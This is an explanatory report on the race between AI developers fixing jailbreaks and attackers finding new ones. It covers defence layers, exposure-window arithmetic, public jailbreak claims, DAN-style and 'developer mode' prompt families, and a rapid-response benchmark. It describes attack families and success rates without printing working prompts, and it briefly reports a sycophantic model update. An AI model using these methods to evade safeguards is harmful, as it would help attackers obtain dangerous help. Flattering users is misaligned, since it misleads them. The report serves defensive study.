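# How fast AI developers fix jailbreaks, and how fast attackers find new ones

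## What can be changed in a deployed model, and how quickly

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large language models on their own servers, and users send text to the models and get text back. Before release, the companies train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a nerve agent or ransomware. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to help anyway. A jailbreak may work on only one question and yield a vague answer, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a domain. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, focuses on universal jailbreaks. It assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works once would be of little use.

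A developer that hosts its own model can change the system after release. Attackers find a jailbreak, the developer notices and fixes it, and attackers start looking for another. How much of the time the service is open to misuse depends on how long each step takes, and the time needed for a fix depends mostly on which part of the system the developer changes.

### Why training leaves jailbreaks possible

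A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes most safety training as reweighting those probabilities. Harmful answers become rarer, but any answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. If a prompt draws a harmful answer with probability p, someone who sends it n times gets at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming independent draws. For p = 0.001 and a thousand tries, that is 63%. The attacker can also try to raise p by rewording the prompt. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of just under 7% per attempt would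 produce that figure.

Dutt and colleagues also added filters to a range of models and tested them with increasing budgets. The rate of harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero. They scored harm by matching keywords, so the exact rate at which it levelled off deserves little weight.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves a related limit. Suppose that safety requires some function of the model to take exact values throughout one region of inputs, and that usefulness requires exact values throughout another. If the network consists of smooth (specifically, real-analytic) operations, its values on any small open region determine its values across the whole connected space around it. One setting of the weights can then meet both requirements only if both sets of values come from the same function. The theorem covers only exact compliance, so it doesn't rule out a model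 that comes close to meeting both requirements, which is all that developers hope for.

Using a separate filter to block harmful prompts does not avoid the problem in principle. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models and some sources of harmful prompts, no efficient filter can tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones. In one of its constructions, the model and the attacker share a secret key, which an ordinary chatbot user does not have.

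The experiments are more informative than the theorems. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some guarded against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to turn an AI agent against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The group adapted its attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. None of the 12 proved robust, including the three that trained the model itself on examples of attacks.

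Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a large computing budget, so their result shows that these defences can be broken but not how long that takes. The time and cost vary greatly between systems. The UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also records that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The research group FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compared four leading models in July 2026 and found that the cost of a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between them. For two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

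A developer sees a jailbreak as one prompt or a handful, but the same idea can take any number of other forms. Training or tuning on those prompts teaches the system about similar inputs, and attackers can switch to prompts that look different. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke adds an optimised instruction to the model's prompt. Its designers had tuned that instruction on earlier attacks, and new ones succeeded 96% to 98% of the time. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports the same weakness in separate detectors. The well-known LlamaGuard stopped as few as 12% of attacks of a kind absent from its training. The paper's own detector learned to stop all of them within a median of two updates, so the problem was a lack of examples.

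### The layers, slowest first

The main model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, take longest to change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process in detail. The company fine-tunes a base model on good example answers, then uses reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers with a mix of reward signals and shifts the weights towards the higher-scoring ones. Staff test many small adjustments separately and merge them into one candidate. The candidate then goes through automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with experienced testers, safety checks and a trial on a small number of users. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and those were aimed at personality and helpfulness. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) say in *JailbreaksOverTime* that the safety training in deployed models is often months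 or more behind the latest jailbreaks because retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive.

Changing the weights can also alter behaviour that the developer didn't mean to change. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a GPT-4o update that proved sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, and the evaluations and user trial had looked good too. Reverting to the previous version took about 24 hours, which was much quicker than updating the model. But reverting doesn't help against a jailbreak that also worked on the previous version.

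The next option is to retrain a safeguard classifier, a separate, usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. This leaves the main model unchanged. The developer collects examples of the new jailbreak and harmless examples that look similar, trains the classifier on them, and checks for false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier blocks. In May 2025, Anthropic proposed getting enough examples by generating synthetic jailbreaks that resemble the one it had found, a technique known as proliferation. According to its safeguards report from the same month, it can often adjust existing classifiers in 1 to 10 days. Anthropic expects to need weeks to months for attacks that expose a fundamental weakness and call for a new technique or architecture.

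Much of that time goes into release rather than training. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the networking company Cisco updates the detectors it sells. Cisco deploys a new version beside the old one and runs it on a large store of past prompts. Analysts study where the two versions disagree. The new version then runs in shadow mode, scoring live traffic without blocking any of it. Cisco moves customers over gradually and can roll back at every stage. The process takes "several days to weeks". Cisco accepts the delay because a retrained detector may suddenly block something that a customer's business relies on.

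*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the slower, architectural kind of repair. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and attackers found ways to get answers that looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the request. Anthropic addressed this with a classifier that reads the two together, which took about 50% more compute to run. After further redesign, a first stage that needs little compute now screens all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. The final design uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the first combined classifier. It flags 0.05% of real traffic, against 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues still write that "no defenses are perfectly robust".

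A developer can make a classifier stricter without retraining it, by lowering the score at which it blocks a request. Anthropic calls the extra range of blocked requests a "safety margin" and made it wider for Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, than for earlier models. This also blocks legitimate requests from ordinary users, many of whom, in Fable 5's case, are programmers and security staff.

A jailbreak detector can also become less effective if it isn't updated. Piet and colleagues trained one on a month of jailbreaks and harmless requests from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining the detector weekly on its own labels kept the miss rate low without further human labelling. The study assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, so the miss rate could well rise faster in a live service.

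Probes are even smaller. A probe is a tiny classifier that reads a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text, instead of the text itself. Because the model has already computed these numbers, a probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The best did about as well as full language models given the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters for a 501-billion-parameter model built by the company Reflection AI. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, the probe caught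 93.1% of harmful passages. With one extra graphics processor, it slowed the service's output by 0.6%.

Most of the work in building a probe goes into its training data. Reflection AI used more than a million labelled passages from outside vendors and an automated attacker, with a language model judging each passage in context. A developer with such a pipeline running can probably add a new jailbreak to the data and retrain the probe within days, though it must release the probe as carefully as any other classifier. Probes are also brittle. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and their improvements did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapted. When a developer changes the model's weights, its activations change too, so the probe needs training again.

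A system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of every conversation to instruct the model, so updating it means editing a few sentences. When OpenAI realised on Sunday, April 27, 2025 that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong, it changed the system prompt late that night and then began restoring the old weights. A bad edit can cause problems just as quickly. OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, wrote that the system message used at launch had "unintended behavior effects". Instructions in the prompt are also weak protection against determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues tested two prompt-based defences against prompt injection. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time.

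Text filters match patterns of characters. Cisco writes its rules in YARA, a tool from malware detection. An analyst writes a rule that captures the new attack, runs it over the stored prompts to see what else it would block, and releases it in stages. The detector models don't change, so the team can reuse their stored scores, and the test is quick and takes little computation. A rule matches only what its text specifies, so it is safe to release early but easy to evade by rewording. Swanda and colleagues use such rules for protection while they retrain a detector. A careless rule can still do great harm, and they cite the security company CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 as a warning.

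The fastest change a developer can make is to who may use the system. Suspending an account, or reserving a capability for vetted customers, requires no training data and hardly any testing. In June 2026 a US government directive cut off access to Fable 5, and Anthropic announced it the day the letter arrived, in a statement that Willison reproduced. But a ban does not fix the jailbreak. The banned person can open another account, and anyone else who knows the method can keep using it. Access rules also shut out honest users. Anthropic expected to block even authorised penetration testing on Fable 5, in which clients hire people to try to break into their own systems, until it had a better way to admit people it could trust.

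### Four clocks

Attackers and developers each have two measures of speed. The first for attackers is the time to first jailbreak, which runs from a model's release to the first working jailbreak of a stated severity. This measure is of little use without the severity, because someone may find a trivial jailbreak within an hour. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. Anthropic may raise the level if no fix is available in the near term.

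The developer's first measure is the time to detection, which runs from when an attacker finds the jailbreak until the developer learns of it through a bug report, monitoring or a public forum. The time to a live fix runs from then until a repair protects all traffic. The exposure window is the sum of the two. The attackers' second measure is the time from when the fix goes live until somebody gets past it.

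OpenAI's sycophancy episode involved no attacker, but it shows how long a developer took to notice and fix a problem in a deployed model. The bad update began reaching users on a Thursday. By Sunday the company was sure something was wrong, and it released a partial fix that night. The full rollback began on Monday and took about another day. A faster repair tool would have saved very little time, because noticing the problem took days while the first repair took hours.

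### The exposed share of time

The clocks combine into one number, the exposed share of time: the fraction of a deployment during which at least one serious jailbreak works. In the simplest case only one jailbreak exists at a time. The service is secure for B days on average, from the last fix to the next discovery. Then it is open for W days on average, while the developer detects and repairs. Over N rounds the service is open for N × W days out of N × (B + W), and N cancels:

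exposed share = W / (B + W)

On an invented service with B = 10, the share is 2/12, or about 17%, if detection and repair take two days, and 10/20, or 50%, if they take ten. Anthropic's range of 1 to 10 days for adjusting a classifier would mean a share between 9% and 50% on this service, even if Anthropic learned of every jailbreak as soon as it existed. To keep the share at 5%, the developer would have to complete both detection and repair within about 13 hours, and for 1%, in under two and a half hours. A tested classifier update takes too long for either target, but a text filter, a changed threshold or a ban might be fast enough.

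Individual gaps can vary, but the formula assumes that the averages hold steady, which is a strong assumption when attackers' tools improve every few months. It also assumes that every fix works and that attackers find nothing new while a jailbreak is open. It counts days rather than harm, so a day when one hobbyist has a jailbreak counts the same as a day when it is widely shared online.

Attackers do not wait for one jailbreak to be fixed before finding another. Suppose instead that discoveries arrive at random, on average B days apart, and that the developer repairs each one separately in W days. The share of time with at least one jailbreak open is then 1 − e^(−W/B). With B = 10, this is 18% for W = 2, close to the earlier result, but 63% for W = 10. A developer that can repair only one jailbreak at a time does worse. If all W days are spent on repair work, the share of time with at least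 one open is W/B, which reaches 100% when W equals B. If W is greater than B, the backlog grows without limit.

A jailbreak that is kept private takes longer to detect. Suppose again that jailbreaks come one at a time, with B = 10, but that nine in ten last two days and the tenth stays secret for 60. Ten rounds then take 178 days, and the service is open for 78 of them, or 44%. A developer that never learned of the secret jailbreak would count 18 open days and report 10%. Faster repair would not lower the true figure much, because 60 of the 78 open days come from a jailbreak that nobody is repairing. In practice, fewer people can use a secret jailbreak, which limits the harm but does not make the developer's count more accurate.

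Fixes that also block variants of a jailbreak lengthen B, the time an attacker needs to find a new one. If a fix stops only the exact prompt and an attacker can reword it in an hour, a two-day repair cycle leaves the service open 98% of the time. If the fix covers enough variants to raise B from 10 days to 30, the same repair cycle leaves it open 6% of the time. This share depends only on the ratio of the repair time W to B, so a slower, broader fix reduces it whenever B grows by a larger factor than W. For instance, taking five days instead of two to raise B from 10 days to 30 lowers the share from 17% to 14%.

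Some evidence suggests that a better design lengthens B. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, red-teamers (people who attack a system with its developer's consent) found four universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's earlier classifiers, after an average of 27 hours of work. Against the classifier that reads the request and answer together, they found one, which took 100 hours. A single success is thin evidence, and hours of work don't convert directly into calendar time because many people can search at once. The improvement also came from a change of architecture, a kind of repair for which Anthropic allows weeks to months. Developers therefore have reason to respond to a jailbreak twice, as Cisco does, first with a narrow rule that blocks the known prompt and later with a retrained detector that makes the next jailbreak harder to find.

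## How soon public jailbreaks appear after a release, and how long they work

Someone usually announces a jailbreak of a major new model within days of its release, sometimes within hours. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, at least three groups, including the security company NeuralTrust, said they had broken it within a day. Red Hot Cyber's *GPT-5 Hacked in 24 Hours. Experts Find Surprising Weaknesses* (2025) reported that NeuralTrust had needed two days to jailbreak xAI's Grok 4. That week, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have jailbroken gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download, on the day of its release. Dataconomy (2025) described his screenshots.

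Pliny and 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, both claimed in June 2026 to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Pliny published first, and VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* covers his claim and Anthropic's denial. A few days later, Hall (2026) wrote in 0DIN's post *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that the programme had found 11 working jailbreaks within hours of the release.

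| Model and release date | Who claimed a jailbreak, and when | What it unlocked | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | NeuralTrust, within two days | Not reported | Not reported |
| gpt-oss, August 5, 2025 | Pliny, on day one | Instructions for methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, VX nerve agent and malware | Not reported |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX, within a day | Instructions for a Molotov cocktail (NeuralTrust and Tenable) | A general statement about improving safeguards |
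| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | Pliny, within days | Cybersecurity and chemistry content, and an alleged system prompt | Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 0DIN, on day one (published June 16) | Not reported | Not reported |

There are no prominent, dated public claims of jailbreaks for the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that the models are safe, because people can keep working jailbreaks private.

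### What "broken within a day" can mean

The jailbreaks claimed for GPT-5 were mild. NeuralTrust got the model to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail after three prompts, and Tenable did the same after four. GPT-5 should have refused, but the basic idea is common knowledge, and one such answer is not evidence that the same approach would work for a nerve agent or ransomware.

Pliny's gpt-oss screenshots covered four topics, including the nerve agent VX, so they may have come closer to a universal jailbreak. But a reader can't tell from a screenshot whether the instructions are correct. Before release, OpenAI had fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and its safety advisers concluded that even then the model stayed below the company's high-risk thresholds. If they were right, jailbreaking the model would add little danger in those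 two fields. The finding is less relevant to VX, a chemical weapon.

A leaked system prompt might help someone plan an attack, but it isn't a jailbreak, because the model has not given any harmful help. Anthropic has not confirmed that the Fable 5 prompt Pliny posted is authentic. The US government made a separate claim about Fable 5. Anthropic called that case "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and an outside expert did not consider it a bypass. None of the published accounts of these cases demonstrates a universal jailbreak, which can take expert testers many hours to find.

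Whether an answer counts as a jailbreak also depends on whether the developer meant to block it. Anthropic has published a list of cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are designed to prevent, and another list of harms they are not designed to prevent. Someone who gets an answer involving a harm on the second list has not evaded the classifiers.

Researchers use different standards too. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven well-known studies decide whether an attack has succeeded. One counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Others assess whether the reply answers the question, how harmful it is, or whether it violates OpenAI's usage policy. A rambling reply with no usable information could count as a success in one study and a failure in another. *JailMeter* counts only replies that completely answer the original harmful question.

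Judges can disagree even with an agreed standard. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave 6,840 suspected jailbreaks to five judge models from different companies. The share of replies judged harmful ranged from 20% to 66.5%, depending on the judge. In a small sample that Franco read by hand, about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks began with a refusal or a disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content, so a judge that reads only the opening would miss them.

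Test conditions also matter, so two published success rates for the same model may differ even if the model has not changed. The security company SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 and scored it 13.6% for safety with no safety instructions in the system prompt, and 57.1% with a basic set. A company that builds on the bare model and a person who uses a finished product may therefore face quite different risks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes tests of seven models in which the attacks stayed fixed but the models' prior instructions varied, for instance by giving the model an expert role or a casual tone. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, the attack succeeded more often under at least one of these settings than with no prior context. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that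 develops AI benchmarks, acknowledges that choices about how to run the test could affect the scores in the benchmark's earlier versions.

Most of the people who announced these breaks had something to gain. Tenable published its GPT-5 result on its own website under a headline that included its name. In *Prompts behind the day one GPT-5 jailbreak* (Çelebi, 2025), a NeuralTrust engineer recommends "a proper red teaming and AI gateway" as protection, and NeuralTrust sells that kind of product. Hall's post advertises 0DIN's scanner. These companies found real weaknesses, but they get more publicity from announcing a break quickly than from waiting to establish how serious it is. Coverage of a break may not add any detail. Schneier (2026) wrote two sentences in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* and did not say what the jailbreak had unlocked. A reader commented that the vast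 majority of users could not do what Pliny does.

Developers have the opposite interest. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's response that Pliny had not achieved a real jailbreak. Asked about GPT-5, OpenAI gave a statement that neither accepted nor rejected the claims, and NeuralTrust said it had contacted the company and heard nothing back. No neutral party published a ruling in any of these cases on whether the claim was true and how much harm the jailbreak could do. The dates in the table are therefore better evidence of how soon people announce jailbreaks than of how soon serious ones exist.

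### Old techniques on new models

The people who broke GPT-5 in a day built on existing methods. NeuralTrust had disclosed its main technique in June 2025, two months before the release. According to Çelebi, the same attack had already worked on earlier GPT models, Google's Gemini and Grok 4. Tenable used a method close to another known technique. All 11 of 0DIN's jailbreaks for Fable 5 came from its existing catalogue, which it runs against every new model as soon as it can.

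When someone jailbreaks a model soon after its release, they often had a stock of attacks ready beforehand, and one of them still worked. Developers can partly guard against this by testing the model against every published technique before release, but they cannot test it against techniques that attackers or security companies have kept private.

### How long jailbreak prompts lasted in 2023

The most detailed history of public jailbreaks covers ChatGPT's first year. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They identified 1,405 jailbreaks from 803 accounts using the tags that users had given the prompts, and two of the researchers reviewed the extracted prompts by hand. Nearly four in five of the accounts shared only one jailbreak,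 but 28 kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active did so for 250 days, quickly adapting prompts written for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Shen and colleagues then grouped prompts with similar wording into families. The great majority of families were small, and these circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 largest lasted 208 days on average. The longest-lived of these relied on a fictitious "developer mode". It first appeared on February 8, 2023, and variants were still appearing 280 days later, on November 15. Piet and colleagues report that a prompt of that name was the most popular on the website JailbreakChat on June 9, 2023. Users could change their votes whenever a prompt stopped working, so its popularity four months after the family appeared suggests that it still worked for many people.

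Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each large family on 390 questions about topics that OpenAI's policy prohibited, with five repetitions, for a total of 107,250 test cases. The prompts succeeded 69% of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and the best one almost always succeeded. The model answered 41% of the questions even without a jailbreak, because some were about political lobbying or legal advice, which it often answered when asked directly. On illegal activity, the jailbreaks raised the rate from 5% to 52%.

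Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. That figure is easy to misread, because a prompt can stay online long after it stops working. The same tests on three dated versions of GPT-3.5 are better evidence of how long the prompts were effective:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Direct questions answered | Average success with jailbreaks | Success of the best jailbreak |
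|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 13, 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 6, 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The June update did almost nothing against these jailbreaks, while the November update, which took effect 146 days later, stopped most of them. The frozen versions cannot show whether OpenAI had started blocking some prompts on the ChatGPT website between the two updates.

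The November version answered direct questions as often as before, so OpenAI had probably targeted the jailbreak prompts rather than the model's general willingness to answer. The model refused even to add one and one when the question came with a blocked jailbreak, and attackers now did worse with a well-known jailbreak than by asking directly.

But the fix, which OpenAI had taken months to ship, was narrow. When Shen and colleagues automatically altered a tenth of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 48% to 86%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten altered versions to do better than the original prompt. Three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes.

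*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) traces the same cycle in successive versions of a prompt known as DAN. As OpenAI learned to recognise the older versions, their success rates fell, and users wrote new ones. The latest version in the study worked in all 200 attempts.

These histories probably miss much of what attackers kept private. One large family of jailbreaks in the data from Shen and colleagues started on Discord and took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A developer who watched only public forums would have learned of it more than three months late. Its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, so that OpenAI would not notice.

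### The same attacks on successive models

By 2026, old jailbreak prompts no longer worked well against the leading models. Franco tested fixed disguises and templates, including role-play prompts in the style of DAN, on two Claude models, with nearly 47,000 attempts on each. These prompts succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5.

Other tests also suggest that newer models resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes the improvement partly to new training techniques, and also mentions a programme of jailbreak testing and repair. OpenAI chose the tests and could have trained against similar attacks, so the model may do less well against unfamiliar ones. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes an attack from May 2026 that became much weaker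 on GPT-5.6 Sol, after the researchers had disclosed it to developers, but still sometimes worked.

Hall and Franco both followed the Claude models over several releases. Hall counted how many of 0DIN's catalogued jailbreaks worked on each model. Franco used an attacking language model to write prompts for 7,826 harmful requests. Some attacks used the target's answers to search for a better prompt, while others made a single attempt at persuasion. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the five judge models agreed.

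| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogued jailbreaks that worked (Hall) | 130 | 91 | 11, test cut short | Not tested |
| Success rate of search (Franco) | Not tested | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate of persuasion (Franco) | Not tested | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both kinds of attack combined (Franco) | Not tested | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Hall and Franco both found that Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks much better than Opus 4.8, but Hall's figures probably exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing, so more of the catalogue might have worked. The catalogue also consists of attacks that succeeded on some earlier model, and developers have had time to block those specific attacks. Franco's attacker wrote new prompts for each target, which better tests whether the model had become harder to break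 in general. The success rate fell by about half in Franco's test, compared with almost 90% in Hall's count.

Fable 5.1 appears to be less resistant to jailbreaks than Fable 5. In Franco's tests, the combined success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 was three times the rate for Fable 5 and higher than the rate for the older Opus 4.8. Persuasion succeeded about 18 times as often as it had against Fable 5. A single attempt with no feedback from the target now did nearly as well as a full search.

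The size of that setback is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may have written better prompts. Franco points out that a stronger attacker should not have made the target look safer anywhere, but successful searches on child-safety topics fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. This is a fair argument that the new attacker does not explain the whole change, but that attacker could still have been much better at persuasion and a little worse at some searches. Franco has not run the new attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the matter. The ranking also depends on how many judges must agree. If one judge's vote is enough, Opus 4.8 ranks slightly worse than Fable 5.1, while Fable 5 is the safest under every rule.

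Attacks succeeded less often against Fable 5 partly because it replied to only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, search succeeded about 10% of the time against both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 12% against Fable 5.1. Persuasion still succeeded less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.5%) among these attempts. An attempt that gets no reply has still failed, but a developer could lose this benefit by making the next model less quick to refuse, perhaps because users of the previous one had complained about blocked requests.

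An update can also remove a protection by accident. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with its external biology classifiers switched off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although the comparable version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and the updated variant it received on November 6 refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have blocked these requests even if nobody had noticed the problem.

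### What a new release does to the attacker's clock

After each release, attackers have to check which of their methods still work, but they may also find weaknesses that the old model did not have. The effect of frequent releases on the defender depends on how many known attacks still work on the new model. Suppose a developer releases a model every 60 days, one known technique works on each new model, and the developer needs ten days to fix it. Those techniques alone leave the service vulnerable for 10 days in 60, or 17% of the time. With a release every 30 days, the share doubles to 33%.

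Releases can also end jailbreaks that the developer never learned about. If a secret jailbreak would otherwise last 60 days but fails on the next model, releasing a model every 30 days limits it to 30 days at most. More frequent releases don't hinder an attacker whose private method works on every new model.

This benefit also depends on the developer withdrawing the old model or protecting it too, because a jailbreak that the new release stops may still work on an older version. Developers often keep several generations in service, and an attacker can choose the least protected one that is capable enough for the task. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, Willison recorded an error message that directed users to Opus 4.8. Users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By Hall's incomplete count, about eight times as many catalogued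 jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, though Opus 4.8 is less capable, so jailbreaking it is less useful to an attacker.

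## Experiments in updating a jailbreak detector from a few examples

A useful fix for a jailbreak has to stop rewordings that nobody has sent yet, but the developer may have only one prompt to work from. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) tested whether a developer could build such a fix from a single example. Some of the researchers were at Anthropic, and six months later the company published a plan to use the same method to fix jailbreaks within days.

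Peng and colleagues observed that defences meant to withstand every jailbreak keep failing, sometimes within hours of release. They suggested that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, watch for them, and block the whole family of similar attacks soon after seeing the first one. To measure how well this could work, they built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench.

### One round of attack and repair

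The benchmark covers six known families of jailbreak. Broadly, the attacker rewords a request until it works, hides it inside another task, tells the model that its rules have changed, fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, approaches the topic gradually over a conversation, or encodes the text. Peng and colleagues ran each kind of attack on three sets of 100 harmful requests. One set supplied the examples the defender would see, and another tested the updated defence on new attacks of the same kind. For the third set, they changed the attack, for instance by adding another disguise, to imitate someone adapting a known jailbreak. No request appeared in more than one set, so a defence could not do well just by memorising topics.

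The attacks targeted the language models GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Each model had an input guard, a safeguard classifier that reads the user's request but not the model's answer. The guard was Llama-Guard-2-8B, a small model from Meta. Peng and colleagues chose input guards because they add little delay and let the main model show its answer as it writes.

The defender then sees one or more successful jailbreaks from each family. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, reads an example, summarises its strategy and writes a new jailbreak that applies the strategy to a different harmful request. It makes 1,000 attempts per family. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation. It resembles automated red-teaming, but it aims to produce close variants of a known attack instead of new kinds of attack. The variants differ in quality, and some of those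 printed in the paper no longer contain a harmful request.

In the last step, the defender updates the system using the examples, the variants and a set of harmless requests. The benchmark then measures how often the new attacks succeed, with a language model judging the answers, and how many harmless requests the system refuses. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT, which the researchers filtered to remove inappropriate content.

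### Five ways to use the same examples

Peng and colleagues compared five kinds of update. Four change what the system blocks, and the fifth, a defence prompt, is meant to make the main model refuse.

| Method | What the update changes | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A language model writes text patterns, and the system blocks any request that matches one | Cut success more than 15-fold on attacks of the same kind after one example, but did much worse on modified attacks |
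| Fine-tuned guard | Further training changes the guard's weights | Best on both kinds of attack, with the smallest rise in refusals of harmless requests |
| Embedding classifier | A simple statistical model sorts requests using numerical summaries of their meaning | Also lost much of its effect on modified attacks |
| Few-shot guard | The guard's instructions include the five known attacks most similar to the request | Lost less of its effect on modified attacks than the text patterns did |
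| Defence prompt | The system adds a safety reminder to the request before the main model reads it | Sometimes did better on modified attacks than on the originals |

The researchers fine-tuned the guard once on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and variants, mixed with an equal number of harmless requests. They then adjusted the guard's threshold until the system refused as many requests as it had before the update, because a guard can appear to improve simply by blocking more of everything.

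The guard fine-tuned on one example from each family cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, averaged over the three models, and that of modified attacks by 93.6%. These are relative reductions, so if half of all attacks had succeeded before the update, about 0.2% of the same kind and 3.2% of the modified ones would succeed after it.

The protection offered by a 3.2% average success rate depends on why those attacks succeed, which the average doesn't show. If each attempt has an independent 3.2% chance, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a better than even chance of one harmful answer. Someone who needs 40 answers would have to send about 1,250 prompts, and the developer should be able to notice more than a thousand blocked requests from one person. But if one rewording gets past the guard every time, an attacker who finds it can keep using it.

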